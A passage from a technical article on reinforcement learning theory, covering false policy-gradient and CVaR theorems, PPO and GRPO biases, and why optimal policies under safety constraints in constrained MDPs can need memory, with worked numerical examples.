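The 2012 update changes *y* in proportion to 1/8 × 2 − 3/8 × 1 = −1/8. It always lowers *y*, because the data contain the third state more often than the second. But if *x* is 0.9, the policy nearly always reaches the second state, where action 0 is the right choice. Raising *y* also raises the value of the first state, which adds 1/2 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.85 to the derivative. The true derivative is therefore −1/8 + 0.85 = 0.725, so the update moves *y* in the wrong direction.

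When *y* is 1/3, the second and third states are equally valuable, so the update lowers *y* and does not change *x*. If *x* is 0.9, every such step, however small, lowers the objective, so the theorem is false. A learner that starts with *x* = *y* = 0.9 has an objective of about 1.08. It ends with both at 0 and an objective of 0.875, although always taking action 0 would give 1.25.

By then, Degris and colleagues had added an erratum restricting their result to policies with separate weights for each state. Under that condition, improving the choice in one state cannot worsen the choice in another. Imani and colleagues proved a correct theorem for the general case. It has the same form as the policy gradient theorem but weights the states as emphatic TD does. In the example, the second state's weight becomes 1/8 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.575 and the third's becomes 3/8 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.425, which gives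 the true derivative, 0.575 × 2 − 0.425 = 0.725. Their algorithm has the high variance of the followon trace, so they included a setting that reduces the variance but adds bias. In 2026, a machine-checked proof refuted another actor-critic theorem.

### The missing discount factor

On-policy programs commonly contain a different error. The policy-gradient theorem gives a visit at step *t* a weight of γ^*t*. Most implementations use γ when they estimate *Q* but weight every visit equally. With γ = 0.99, the correct weight at step 500 is below 0.01, so late steps in a long episode would barely affect the exact gradient, which gives programmers a practical reason to drop the factor. Philip Thomas pointed out the resulting bias in 2014. Many researchers had thought that the simplified update was still the gradient of some objective, perhaps the undiscounted return.

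Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the policy gradient is not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent starts in a state where the first action leads to a second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. The policy takes the first action with probability *x* in the first state and *y* in the second.

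The discounted return is γ*xy*, so its gradient is γ*y* in the direction of *x* and γ*x* in the direction of *y*. The common update uses γ*y* and *x* instead. If these were the slopes of some function, the function's total change between two points would be the same along every path. But with γ = 1/2, raising *x* from 0 to 1 and then *y* from 0 to 1 gives a change of 0 + 1 = 1, while raising *y* first gives 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. The common update is therefore not the gradient of any function.

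An update that is not a gradient can still lead to a good policy, but Nota and Thomas showed that it may also lead to the worst one. The following example works the same way as theirs. An episode has two decisions, two steps apart, and the policy must use the same probabilities for both. Choosing action 0 at the first decision gives a reward of 1.5 one step later. Choosing action 1 at the second decision gives a reward of 1 immediately. With γ = 1/2, the two deterministic policies compare as follows.

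| | Always action 0 | Always action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted return | 1.5 | 1 |
| Discounted return | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Action 0 is better on both measures. But the common update discounts the reward of 1.5 to 0.75 because it arrives one step after the decision, and counts the later reward of 1 in full because it comes immediately after the decision. The update therefore pushes the policy towards action 1 until the policy always chooses it.

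The theorem was correct in this case. Programmers changed the update and assumed without proof that the guarantee still covered it. The lack of proof does not mean that the change does much harm in ordinary tasks, and programs that omit the factor often work well.

### Trust regions in theory and in PPO

A policy gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a large step can ruin a policy. Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on the damage. Let the advantage of an action be its *Q* minus the value of the state, and let the predicted gain be the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits. Then

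new return ≥ old return + predicted gain − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × *D*.

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, and *D* is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the program always picks the policy that maximises the right-hand side, the return cannot fall, because the right-hand side equals the old return when the policy stays the same.

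The penalty is too strict to use. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *D* is 39,600ε. The predicted gain is at most about 141ε√*D*, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if *D* is below about 0.000013. TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues tested, instead limits the average divergence over the visited states to 0.01, which is nearly 800 times as large. The theorem motivates TRPO, but its guarantee does not apply because TRPO uses this looser limit and estimates the advantages from samples.

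Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave the range. Suppose an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.5, and updates for similar states push it to 0.8. The ratio is now 1.6, where PPO's objective is flat, so that sample does not pull the policy back.

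Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details of the code, such as how it scales rewards, initialises the networks and reduces the step size during training. These details also affected how far the policy moved at each update. Neither the monotonic-improvement theorem nor the clipping rule can therefore explain PPO's success by itself.

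### Bias in GRPO

AI companies used PPO to train language models, and many developers have since adopted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO has no critic. The model writes several answers to each question, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the original version, the update also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Such training usually has no discounting, so the missing factor γ^*t* does no harm, but dividing by the standard deviation and dividing by length both change what the training optimises.

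*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) analysed the effects of GRPO's two divisions. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 words and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. After the division by length, each word of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each word of the short one does, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This bias could explain some of the growth in answer length that developers had taken for deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several open-source versions of PPO. Their version of GRPO removes both divisions, and it kept wrong answers shorter without losing accuracy.

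Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the Objective of Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning?* that when answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO without its division by length in effect performs gradient ascent on the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. Improving from 0 to 10 per cent on a question then counts about three times as much as improving from 45 to 55 per cent. Unlike the update that Nota and Thomas studied, this one is the gradient of a function, though not of the average success rate that developers usually report.

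*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another problem, caused by small groups. If all answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, each with a 10 per cent chance of being correct. In about 43 per cent of groups, all eight are wrong. In the remaining groups, the average reward is about 0.18, well above the true rate of 0.1, so correct answers receive too little credit. On easy questions, they receive too much. Larger groups reduce the bias but require more computation.

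## Safety constraints under which the best policy needs memory, 1984 to 2026

The methods described so far maximise a single reward. Engineers often state safety requirements as limits instead, such as limits on fuel use or the chance of collision. The usual model is the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward subject to limits on one or more costs. Whether the best policy needs memory depends on the kind of limit.

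### Limits on expected cost

In a finite MDP where each limit applies to an expected discounted cost, some stationary policy is optimal for a given starting distribution, although it may have to randomise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits this standard theorem to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

The proof uses the occupancy measure *x*(*s*, *a*), the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*. The expected reward is proportional to the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the reward for each pair, and each expected cost is calculated the same way. For any history-dependent policy, a stationary policy that picks the actions in each state in proportion to the first policy's shares has the same occupancy measure, so it earns the same expected reward at the same expected cost. Memory cannot help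 because the problem depends only on these shares.

The reward and the limits are linear in *x*, so a computer can find the best shares efficiently by linear programming. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with *M* limits, an optimal stationary policy needs at most *M* more actions than one that never randomises. So with a single limit, the agent has to randomise in at most one state.

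This theorem guarantees only that some policy is optimal for the starting distribution the designer chose, whereas the theorem for ordinary MDPs guarantees a policy that is optimal from every state.

### A budget that must hold in every run

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and makes its last choice in state *s*, having already used 0 or 1 of that budget with equal probability. A risky action uses 1 and gives a reward of 10, while a safe action uses nothing and gives a reward of 1.

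| Policy at *s* | Average reward | Average total spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| Always risky | 10 | 1.5 | half |
| Toss a fair coin | 5.5 | 1 | a quarter |
| Risky only if nothing spent so far | 5.5 | 1 | none |

If the budget applies to average spending, the coin toss is as good as any policy. The agent has spent 0.5 on average before it arrives, so it can take the risky action at most half the time, with or without memory.

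If every run has to stay within the budget, the coin toss is not allowed. A Markov policy that takes the risky action with probability *q* exceeds the budget in a fraction *q*/2 of runs, so *q* must be 0 and the policy earns 1. A policy that remembers how much of the budget it has used earns 5.5. The gap grows without limit as the reward for the risky action increases. With a reward of 1,000, the policy with memory would earn 500.5 and the best Markov policy would still earn 1.

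Sometimes the only memory the agent needs is the time step. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, going right ends the episode, and no run may exceed a fixed amount of damage. With a limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Any stationary policy that sometimes goes left will exceed the limit in some runs. If it goes left with probability 1/2, for example, it will go left six times in a row in one run out of 64. The only stationary policy that meets the limit therefore always goes right, and it earns the least. A Markov policy can use the time step to switch after five moves, so it can do as well as any other policy. Knowing the time step doesn't help in the budget example, because it is the same in every run.

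Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured how a stricter limit affects reward. Their example lasts ten steps, and without a limit the agent earns an average reward of 25 at a cost of 25. They limited the cost to 15 in three ways, two of which use CVaR, a risk measure that covers only the worst runs, and searched for the best policies by brute force.

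| What must not exceed 15 | Best stationary policy | Best policy that tracks its spending |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average cost of the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

The first row is consistent with the theorem. In the last row, a policy with memory earns almost 50% more reward than one without. Yang and colleagues note that most work on constrained reinforcement learning has nevertheless searched only among stationary policies.

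### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

In a reach-avoid task, the agent must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with at least a given probability. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, gave a small example in which every optimal policy needs memory. The agent first moves to a safe or an unsafe state with equal probability, then continues from either one to the same junction. There it can go to the goal, for no reward, or to another state, for a reward of 1. At least 40 per cent of runs must reach the goal safely.

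Runs that passed through the unsafe state have already failed. An agent that remembers this takes the payment in all of those runs. In the others it goes to the goal 80 per cent of the time, which gives the required 40 per cent overall. It earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A Markov policy has to go to the goal 80 per cent of the time in every run, and earns 0.2. (Ni and Kamgarpour print 0.1, but their own probabilities give 0.2.)

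The policy with memory earns more reward because it stops taking precautions once it has failed. This is optimal for the problem as stated, but a designer may not want it. A limit on the probability of failure gives the agent no incentive to keep a failed run from getting worse.

An agent doesn't need memory if its only constraint is to stay in a safe set with certainty. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues cite a result in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (2024) that a deterministic stationary policy is then optimal, provided that some policy can stay safe. But if the agent must eventually reach a goal with certainty, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves for the goal, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. Leaving after ten steps earns about 1.998, and leaving after eleven earns slightly more. Only staying forever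 earns 2, but then the agent never reaches the goal. Zeitler and colleagues proved that an algorithm can still find, in polynomial time, a policy that meets such requirements and comes as close to the best possible reward as the designer likes.

### Long-run averages

For tasks with no natural end, engineers often use the average reward and cost per step instead of discounting. A stationary policy is still enough if the process settles in a single group of states under every deterministic stationary policy. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved this and showed that with *K* limits, the policy needs to randomise in at most *K* states.

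The theorem does not extend to processes that can enter any of several separate groups of states and never leave. In 1984 Hordijk and Kallenberg showed in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* that the optimal policy in this general case is randomised and nonstationary, and gave an algorithm for computing it.

A two-state example shows why the best policy can need memory. Each step in Work gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Rest gives no reward and no cost, and an agent that moves there can never return. The agent starts in Work, and its expected average cost must be at most 1/2. A stationary policy that leaves Work with any positive probability eventually leaves, so its long-run average reward is 0. A stationary policy that never leaves has an average cost of 1, which breaks the limit. A policy with memory can do better by tossing a fair coin once, at the first step,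 and then either leaving or staying forever. Its expected average reward is 1/2 and it exactly meets the limit, although half the runs have an average cost of 1.

Stationary policies are nearly sufficient again if the long-run average must stay within the limit in every run. Ross and Varadarajan proved in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) that whenever some policy meets such a limit, stationary policies can meet it and come arbitrarily close to optimal. The agent does not need to remember a running total, as it does with a budget, because what it spends in any finite period does not affect the long-run average.

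### Haviv's example

Separate groups of states cause another problem. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches, and dynamic programming depends on it. Moshe Haviv gave a counterexample for constrained problems in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). The agent must spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average over runs:

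- From the starting state *x*, the process enters group 1 with probability 1/2. It then spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states and earns nothing.
- Otherwise it reaches state *y*, where the agent makes its only choice.
- Action *a* leads to group 2, which pays $10 per step and has few enough bad states to meet the limit.
- Action *b* leads to group 3, which pays $20 per step and has bad states 10 per cent of the time.

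Measured from *x*, action *b* gives an average of 1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 10 = 15 per cent, which exceeds the limit, so the agent has to choose *a*. Measured from *y*, action *b* gives 10 per cent, which is within the limit, and twice the reward, so the policy that is optimal at *x* is not optimal at *y*. An agent that replanned at *y* with the original limit would choose *b*, and its average over many runs would exceed the limit.

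Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied that the policy does stay optimal if the limit changes along the way. Group 1 uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for the half of runs that reach *y*. The limit at *y* is therefore 5 per cent, and only *a* meets it.

They were not satisfied with this answer, because it makes the right action at *y* depend on events that can no longer happen. It can also make the limit far too loose. In their example, a person should be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average. Someone who loses a lottery and lives carefully is broke 20 per cent of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 per cent, the limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01, or 1,020 per cent, so the winner can squander everything. In the same way, a safety limit on an average allows almost any behaviour in situations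 so rare that they hardly affect the average.

Haviv preferred to require every run to meet the limit. This removes the inconsistency, but it leaves no feasible policy in Haviv's own example, because half the runs enter group 1 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggested limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect, which in this example is groups 2 and 3. Action *b* is then the best choice from both *x* and *y*.

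Others kept the original limit and changed the method. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, add the remaining risk allowance to the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and divides its allowance among the possible next states. A Bellman equation holds again with this larger state. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) treats a reach-avoid version of the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the penalties for breaking the limits.

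Applying Bellman's principle to problems with such limits extended it without proof. Which reply is right depends on the limit's purpose. If it caps the total harm from a fleet of machines, the 5 per cent limit at *y* is correct and action *b* would do too much harm. If it protects the person affected by a single run, the harm in other runs is irrelevant.

### Adding the budget to the state

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied limits that the agent's total cost so far must not exceed at any point in any run. For example, a car can't use more fuel than its tank holds, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. They proved that Markov policies can be arbitrarily bad even with one state, two actions and two steps. Policies designed for a limit on expected cost can break an anytime limit by any amount. Lowering the expected-cost limit to leave a safety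 margin can also sacrifice any amount of reward.

Their repair is state augmentation, which adds a summary of the past to the state so that a Markov policy is enough again. For an anytime limit, the total spent so far is a sufficient summary. The method has three steps:

1. Start with the pair (starting state, 0).
2. From each pair, allow only actions that cannot take the total over the budget, and add every pair they can lead to.
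3. Solve the result as an ordinary MDP without limits.

In the budget example, *s* becomes two states, (*s*, 0) and (*s*, 1). The risky action is available only in (*s*, 0), and the ordinary stationary-policy theorem gives the policy that earns 5.5 without randomising. For reach-avoid tasks, Ni and Kamgarpour add a marker with three values: failed, under way, and goal reached.

The drawback is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 100 steps costs 0 or 1, there are at most 101 possible totals. But if the agent can choose whether to incur a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, 30 steps give more than a billion totals. No method can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP. McMahan and Zhu showed that the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.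 Each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, whereas linear programming efficiently solves the version that limits expected costs. With two or more anytime limits, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard.

Exact solutions are still practical if the costs need only a few digits. Otherwise, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a coarser scale. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best exact one, but may exceed the budget by a small amount that the designer chooses. The algorithm is efficient if no single cost is too large. Lowering the budget to compensate for the rounding would keep the policy safe, but it could sacrifice a lot of reward, because the best reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. For example, an agent that arrives at *s* with 1 left in its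 budget can earn a reward of 10, but with 0.99 left it can earn only 1.

Learning algorithms use the same idea. Sootla and colleagues (2022) add the remaining budget to the state and make the reward minus infinity once that budget is negative. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one. This change makes it possible to prove limits on the reward lost during learning and on the total violation, but the method is no longer designed to achieve zero violations in every run.

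### Lagrange multipliers and the duality gap

Many practical methods turn the limit into a penalty. They choose a number λ of at least 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP in which each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. During training, the program raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under the limit.

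In the budget example with a limit on average spending, the limit at *s* is 1/2. If λ is below 9, the risky action is better, and the penalised value is 10 − λ/2. If λ is above 9, the safe action is better, and the penalised value is 1 + λ/2. The penalised value is lowest at λ = 9, where it is 5.5, and this equals the best reward that meets the limit.

In general, by the minimax inequality, the lowest penalised value is never below the best constrained reward, but it can be above it. The difference is the duality gap. If there is a gap, tuning λ solves a different problem from the one the designer posed. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero under these conditions:

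- The reward and the limits are all expected discounted sums.
- The reward and costs per step are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.
- The policy can choose any probabilities in any state.

The result is not obvious, because the expected return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. Grand-Clément's five-state example showed that averaging the action probabilities of two policies can produce a policy much worse than either. The proof instead averages the two policies' occupancy measures. This average is always the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and costs are the averages of the original ones. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

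A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. If it can match any policy's probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupancy measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues use this bound to show that the remaining gap is small for a flexible enough network. At γ = 0.99, however, the bound is 100ε.

The theorem does not cover a requirement that the chance of overspending be zero, because no policy can do better than zero and so Slater's condition fails. It also does not cover uncertain transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy has to allow for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value.

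### Why the right penalty may not give the right policy

When the gap is zero, some λ gives the right value, but that λ may not give the right policy. At λ = 9 in the budget example, the risky and safe actions are equally good. The coin toss is optimal, but so is always taking the risky action, which breaks the limit. At any other λ, the coin toss is not optimal.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple monitoring task with the same problem. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, which leads it to spend a third of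 its time in each place.

Suppose instead that the robot receives 1 per step at the base and a fixed weight per step in each region. There are three cases:

- If the larger weight is above 1, the robot does best to stay in that region forever.
- If both weights are below 1, it does best to return to the base every second step, which leaves at most half its time for the two regions together.
- If the larger weight is exactly 1 and the other is smaller, it has no reason to visit the region with the smaller weight.

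The right policy, which tosses a coin, is among the best only when both weights are exactly 1. Every other policy is then equally good, so no fixed weights make a learner prefer the right one.

The remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates. If it has stayed in one region for too long, that region's weight falls and the other's rises until the robot moves. The weights become part of the state and act as a memory of which requirement is behind. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They assume that some policy meets the limits with a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the measured averages are unbiased. The guarantee holds only while the updates continue. If a designer stops them and keeps the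 last policy, the robot may never leave one region.

The 2019 and 2021 papers have the same four authors. In 2019 they wrote that methods which alternate between updating the policy and the multipliers converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions, but in 2021 they showed that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. The zero-gap theorem still holds because it concerns the value, but it does not establish anything about the final policy.

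### Training language models with a cost model

In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues applied Lagrange multipliers to language models in a method called Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model, which scores harmfulness. The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer, then changed it to a limit on the average so that they could use the Lagrangian method.

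This change matters more than the choice of multiplier. If harmless answers have negative costs, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9, and the average still meets a limit of 0. As in the lottery example, a type of request that is rare in the training data can receive very harmful answers with almost no effect on the average. A stricter limit restricts this but does not rule it out.

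Ties are a less serious problem here because Safe RLHF also uses a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, that penalty leaves a single best policy for each multiplier, so on prompts like those in training, the final model can meet the average limit without further updates.

For a limit that applies within one conversation, a language model already has most of the memory it needs, because its state includes the earlier text. A limit on what one user can obtain over many conversations is like the budget example. A model that sees only the current conversation must either refuse every request that might be the last piece of something dangerous or let some users exceed the limit. To do better, the company needs a record of earlier conversations, kept either by the model or by a separate system.

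### Constrained Policy Optimization and safety filters

In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which extends the trust-region approach of TRPO to limits on expected cost. Their theorem bounds how far a single update can exceed the cost limit, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01 per update, it permits an excess of 1,400 times the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and its researchers found that CPO often failed to keep costs within the limit, while simpler Lagrangian methods were more reliable. They attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors, which the theorem does not take into account.

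A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those that could lead to failure. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not limit how well a policy can perform, as many researchers have assumed it does. Their theorem concerns tasks in which the agent must never enter certain failure states. It shows that training with the filter never leads to failure, and that any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. It also shows that a policy within ε of optimal in the filtered environment is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

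The theorem assumes the following:

- There is a nonempty set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and every training episode starts there.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists. It uses the largest such set, blocks every action that might leave it, and never changes any other action.
- The states, actions and filter meet some technical conditions that hold automatically in finite problems.

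A perfect filter leaves every safe action available and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The filtered environment is therefore an ordinary MDP that offers exactly the safe choices, and the ordinary theory applies. The agent needs no memory because the state already shows whether it can stay safe. But with a spending limit, the filter has to track the total, which supplies the memory that the policy lacks. In the budget example, a policy that always proposes the risky action, combined with a filter that blocks it when the budget is gone, earns 5.5 and never overspends.

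Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a wall. Over five runs of each task, the filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations. The other, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some, but fewer than either CPO or an ordinary algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. CPO had the most violations on the goal task and the second most on the circling task. CPO limits only the average cost, which permits some collisions and crossings, so these counts do not show whether it exceeded its limit. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

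The assumption that a perfect filter exists is the hardest to meet. Exact methods for computing one do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's sensors supply more than 40. The simulating filter worked because a simulator was available and a stopped car is known to be safe. Without a simulator and a known safe state to return to, a designer has to rely on a learned filter, for which the theorem guarantees neither safety nor optimal reward.

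## Planning for bad outcomes and uncertain dynamics, 2005 to 2026

Besides limiting cost, designers can make an agent cautious by changing what it maximises, so that it plans for bad luck or for errors in its model instead of for the average run. Theorists analyse such planning as a game against an imaginary opponent. The order of moves in that game matters a great deal, and a mistake about it stood in the literature for eight years.

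### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Banking regulations rely on it. It is also popular in research on risk-averse reinforcement learning, whose proposed uses include self-driving cars and HIV treatment.

Suppose a policy earns −50 in 20 per cent of runs, 10 in 50 per cent and 100 in 30 per cent. Its average is 25. The worst half of its runs consists of all those that earn −50 and some that earn 10, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is

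(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

An equivalent definition is the lowest average an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, multiplying each by at most 1/α. Here the opponent doubles the probability of −50 to 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to the outcome 10, so the average is again −14.

The ordinary Bellman equation does not work for CVaR. Whether a run ends up in the worst half depends partly on the agent's earlier rewards, so the best action can depend on those rewards as well as on the current state.

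### Adding a risk level to the state

In 2015 Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed augmenting the state in this problem with a risk level between 0 and 1, the share of runs from that point on that count as bad. At each step the opponent divides the bad runs among the possible next states, which sets the risk level in each. The agent picks the best action for every pair of state and risk level.

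A computer has to approximate the risk levels with a grid. Chow and colleagues published theorems that the method finds the optimal policy if the grid is fine enough. Researchers also believed that a single solution would give the best policy for every starting risk level.

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted the claim using an example with only one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it always earns 10. In state 1 it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and either lose 50 with probability 0.4 or win 100 with probability 0.6. The level α is 0.5.

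An agent that gambles has the same outcomes as in the earlier example, so its CVaR is −14. An agent that plays safe earns 0 in the worst half of its runs, so its CVaR is 0. Choosing between the two by coin toss cannot raise the CVaR above 0, because the opponent changes the probabilities of final outcomes, including those of the coin. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

The method gives a different answer. Let ζ be the share of the bad runs that the opponent takes from state 1. In this example ζ is also the risk level in state 1.

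| Share of bad runs from state 1, ζ | Gamble | Play safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The agent chooses a column first, and the opponent then picks the worst row in it. The lowest values in the two columns are −14 and 0, so the right answer is 0. The method instead takes the value of the better action in each row, shown in the last column, and then finds the lowest of these, which is 4. This reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum, so by the minimax inequality the result can be too high but never too low.

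To earn 4, the agent would need to know ζ before it acts. But ζ is only a record of which runs turn out to be bad, not an event in the world, and it depends on the agent's choice. A finer grid would not help, because the values in the table are already exact.

The 2015 result is therefore a false theorem. In this example the harm could be limited to a wrong number, as the two actions tie at ζ = 0.6 and the method may still pick the safe one. Hau and colleagues gave another example in which it picks the wrong action. State 2 always pays 200, and in state 1 the agent has three options:

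- a sure payment of 0
- a moderate gamble, which pays −100 or 400 with equal probability
- a riskier gamble

At α = 0.5 the method computes a CVaR of 100 and chooses either the sure payment or the riskier gamble. Both have a true CVaR of 0, while the moderate gamble has a CVaR of 50. Changing the payments can make the loss arbitrarily large, and a similar failure can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

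### How the error spread

By 2023 several other groups had built on the 2015 result. Hau and colleagues list these:

- Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek (2019) proposed a faster version and claimed that it was optimal too.
- Margaret Chapman and colleagues (2019) used the result to analyse the safety of systems with random disturbances.
- Jin and colleagues (2019) applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles among human drivers.
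- Marc Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended it, without proof, to agents that are still learning the transition probabilities.
- Rui Ding and Eugene Feinberg (2022 and 2023) used it to derive further algorithms.

Chapman's group had hinted in 2019 and 2022 that the exchange might not be valid. Chow's own comments later inspired the paper that refuted the theorem.

Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the error because the underlying formula, which Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved, is correct for a fixed policy. The table agrees with it, since the lowest values in the "Gamble" and "Play safe" columns, −14 and 0, are the true CVaRs. The formula fails only when the maximum over actions moves inside the minimum, so testing it on one policy at a time would not have exposed the error.

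### Why the risk levels do not fit together

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, used the example with three options to explain the failure in more detail. The method's policy takes the sure payment if the risk level in state 1 is at most 0.5 and the riskier gamble otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, the method's opponent does best to take the bad runs equally from both states. The risk level then stays at 0.5, the agent takes the sure payment, and the computed value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 200 = 100.

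But once the agent takes the sure payment, the worst half of all runs are those that pass through state 1. The risk level there should therefore have been 1, but at that level the policy would have gambled. No risk level in state 1 is consistent with both the action the agent takes and the runs that turn out badly. Godbout and Durand proved, for deterministic policies and a fixed number of steps, that the computed value is correct exactly when a consistent set of risk levels exists. Otherwise the value is too high and makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the worse error for a method meant to be cautious.

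They also disproved the belief that one solution could serve every starting level. Half of all runs pass through state 1, and the best choice there changes with α:

| Starting level α | Best choice in state 1 | Where the bad runs come from | Risk level in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | sure payment | half the runs through state 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | moderate gamble | half the runs through each state | 0.5 |
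| 0.75 | riskier gamble | half the runs through state 1, all through state 2 | 0.5 |

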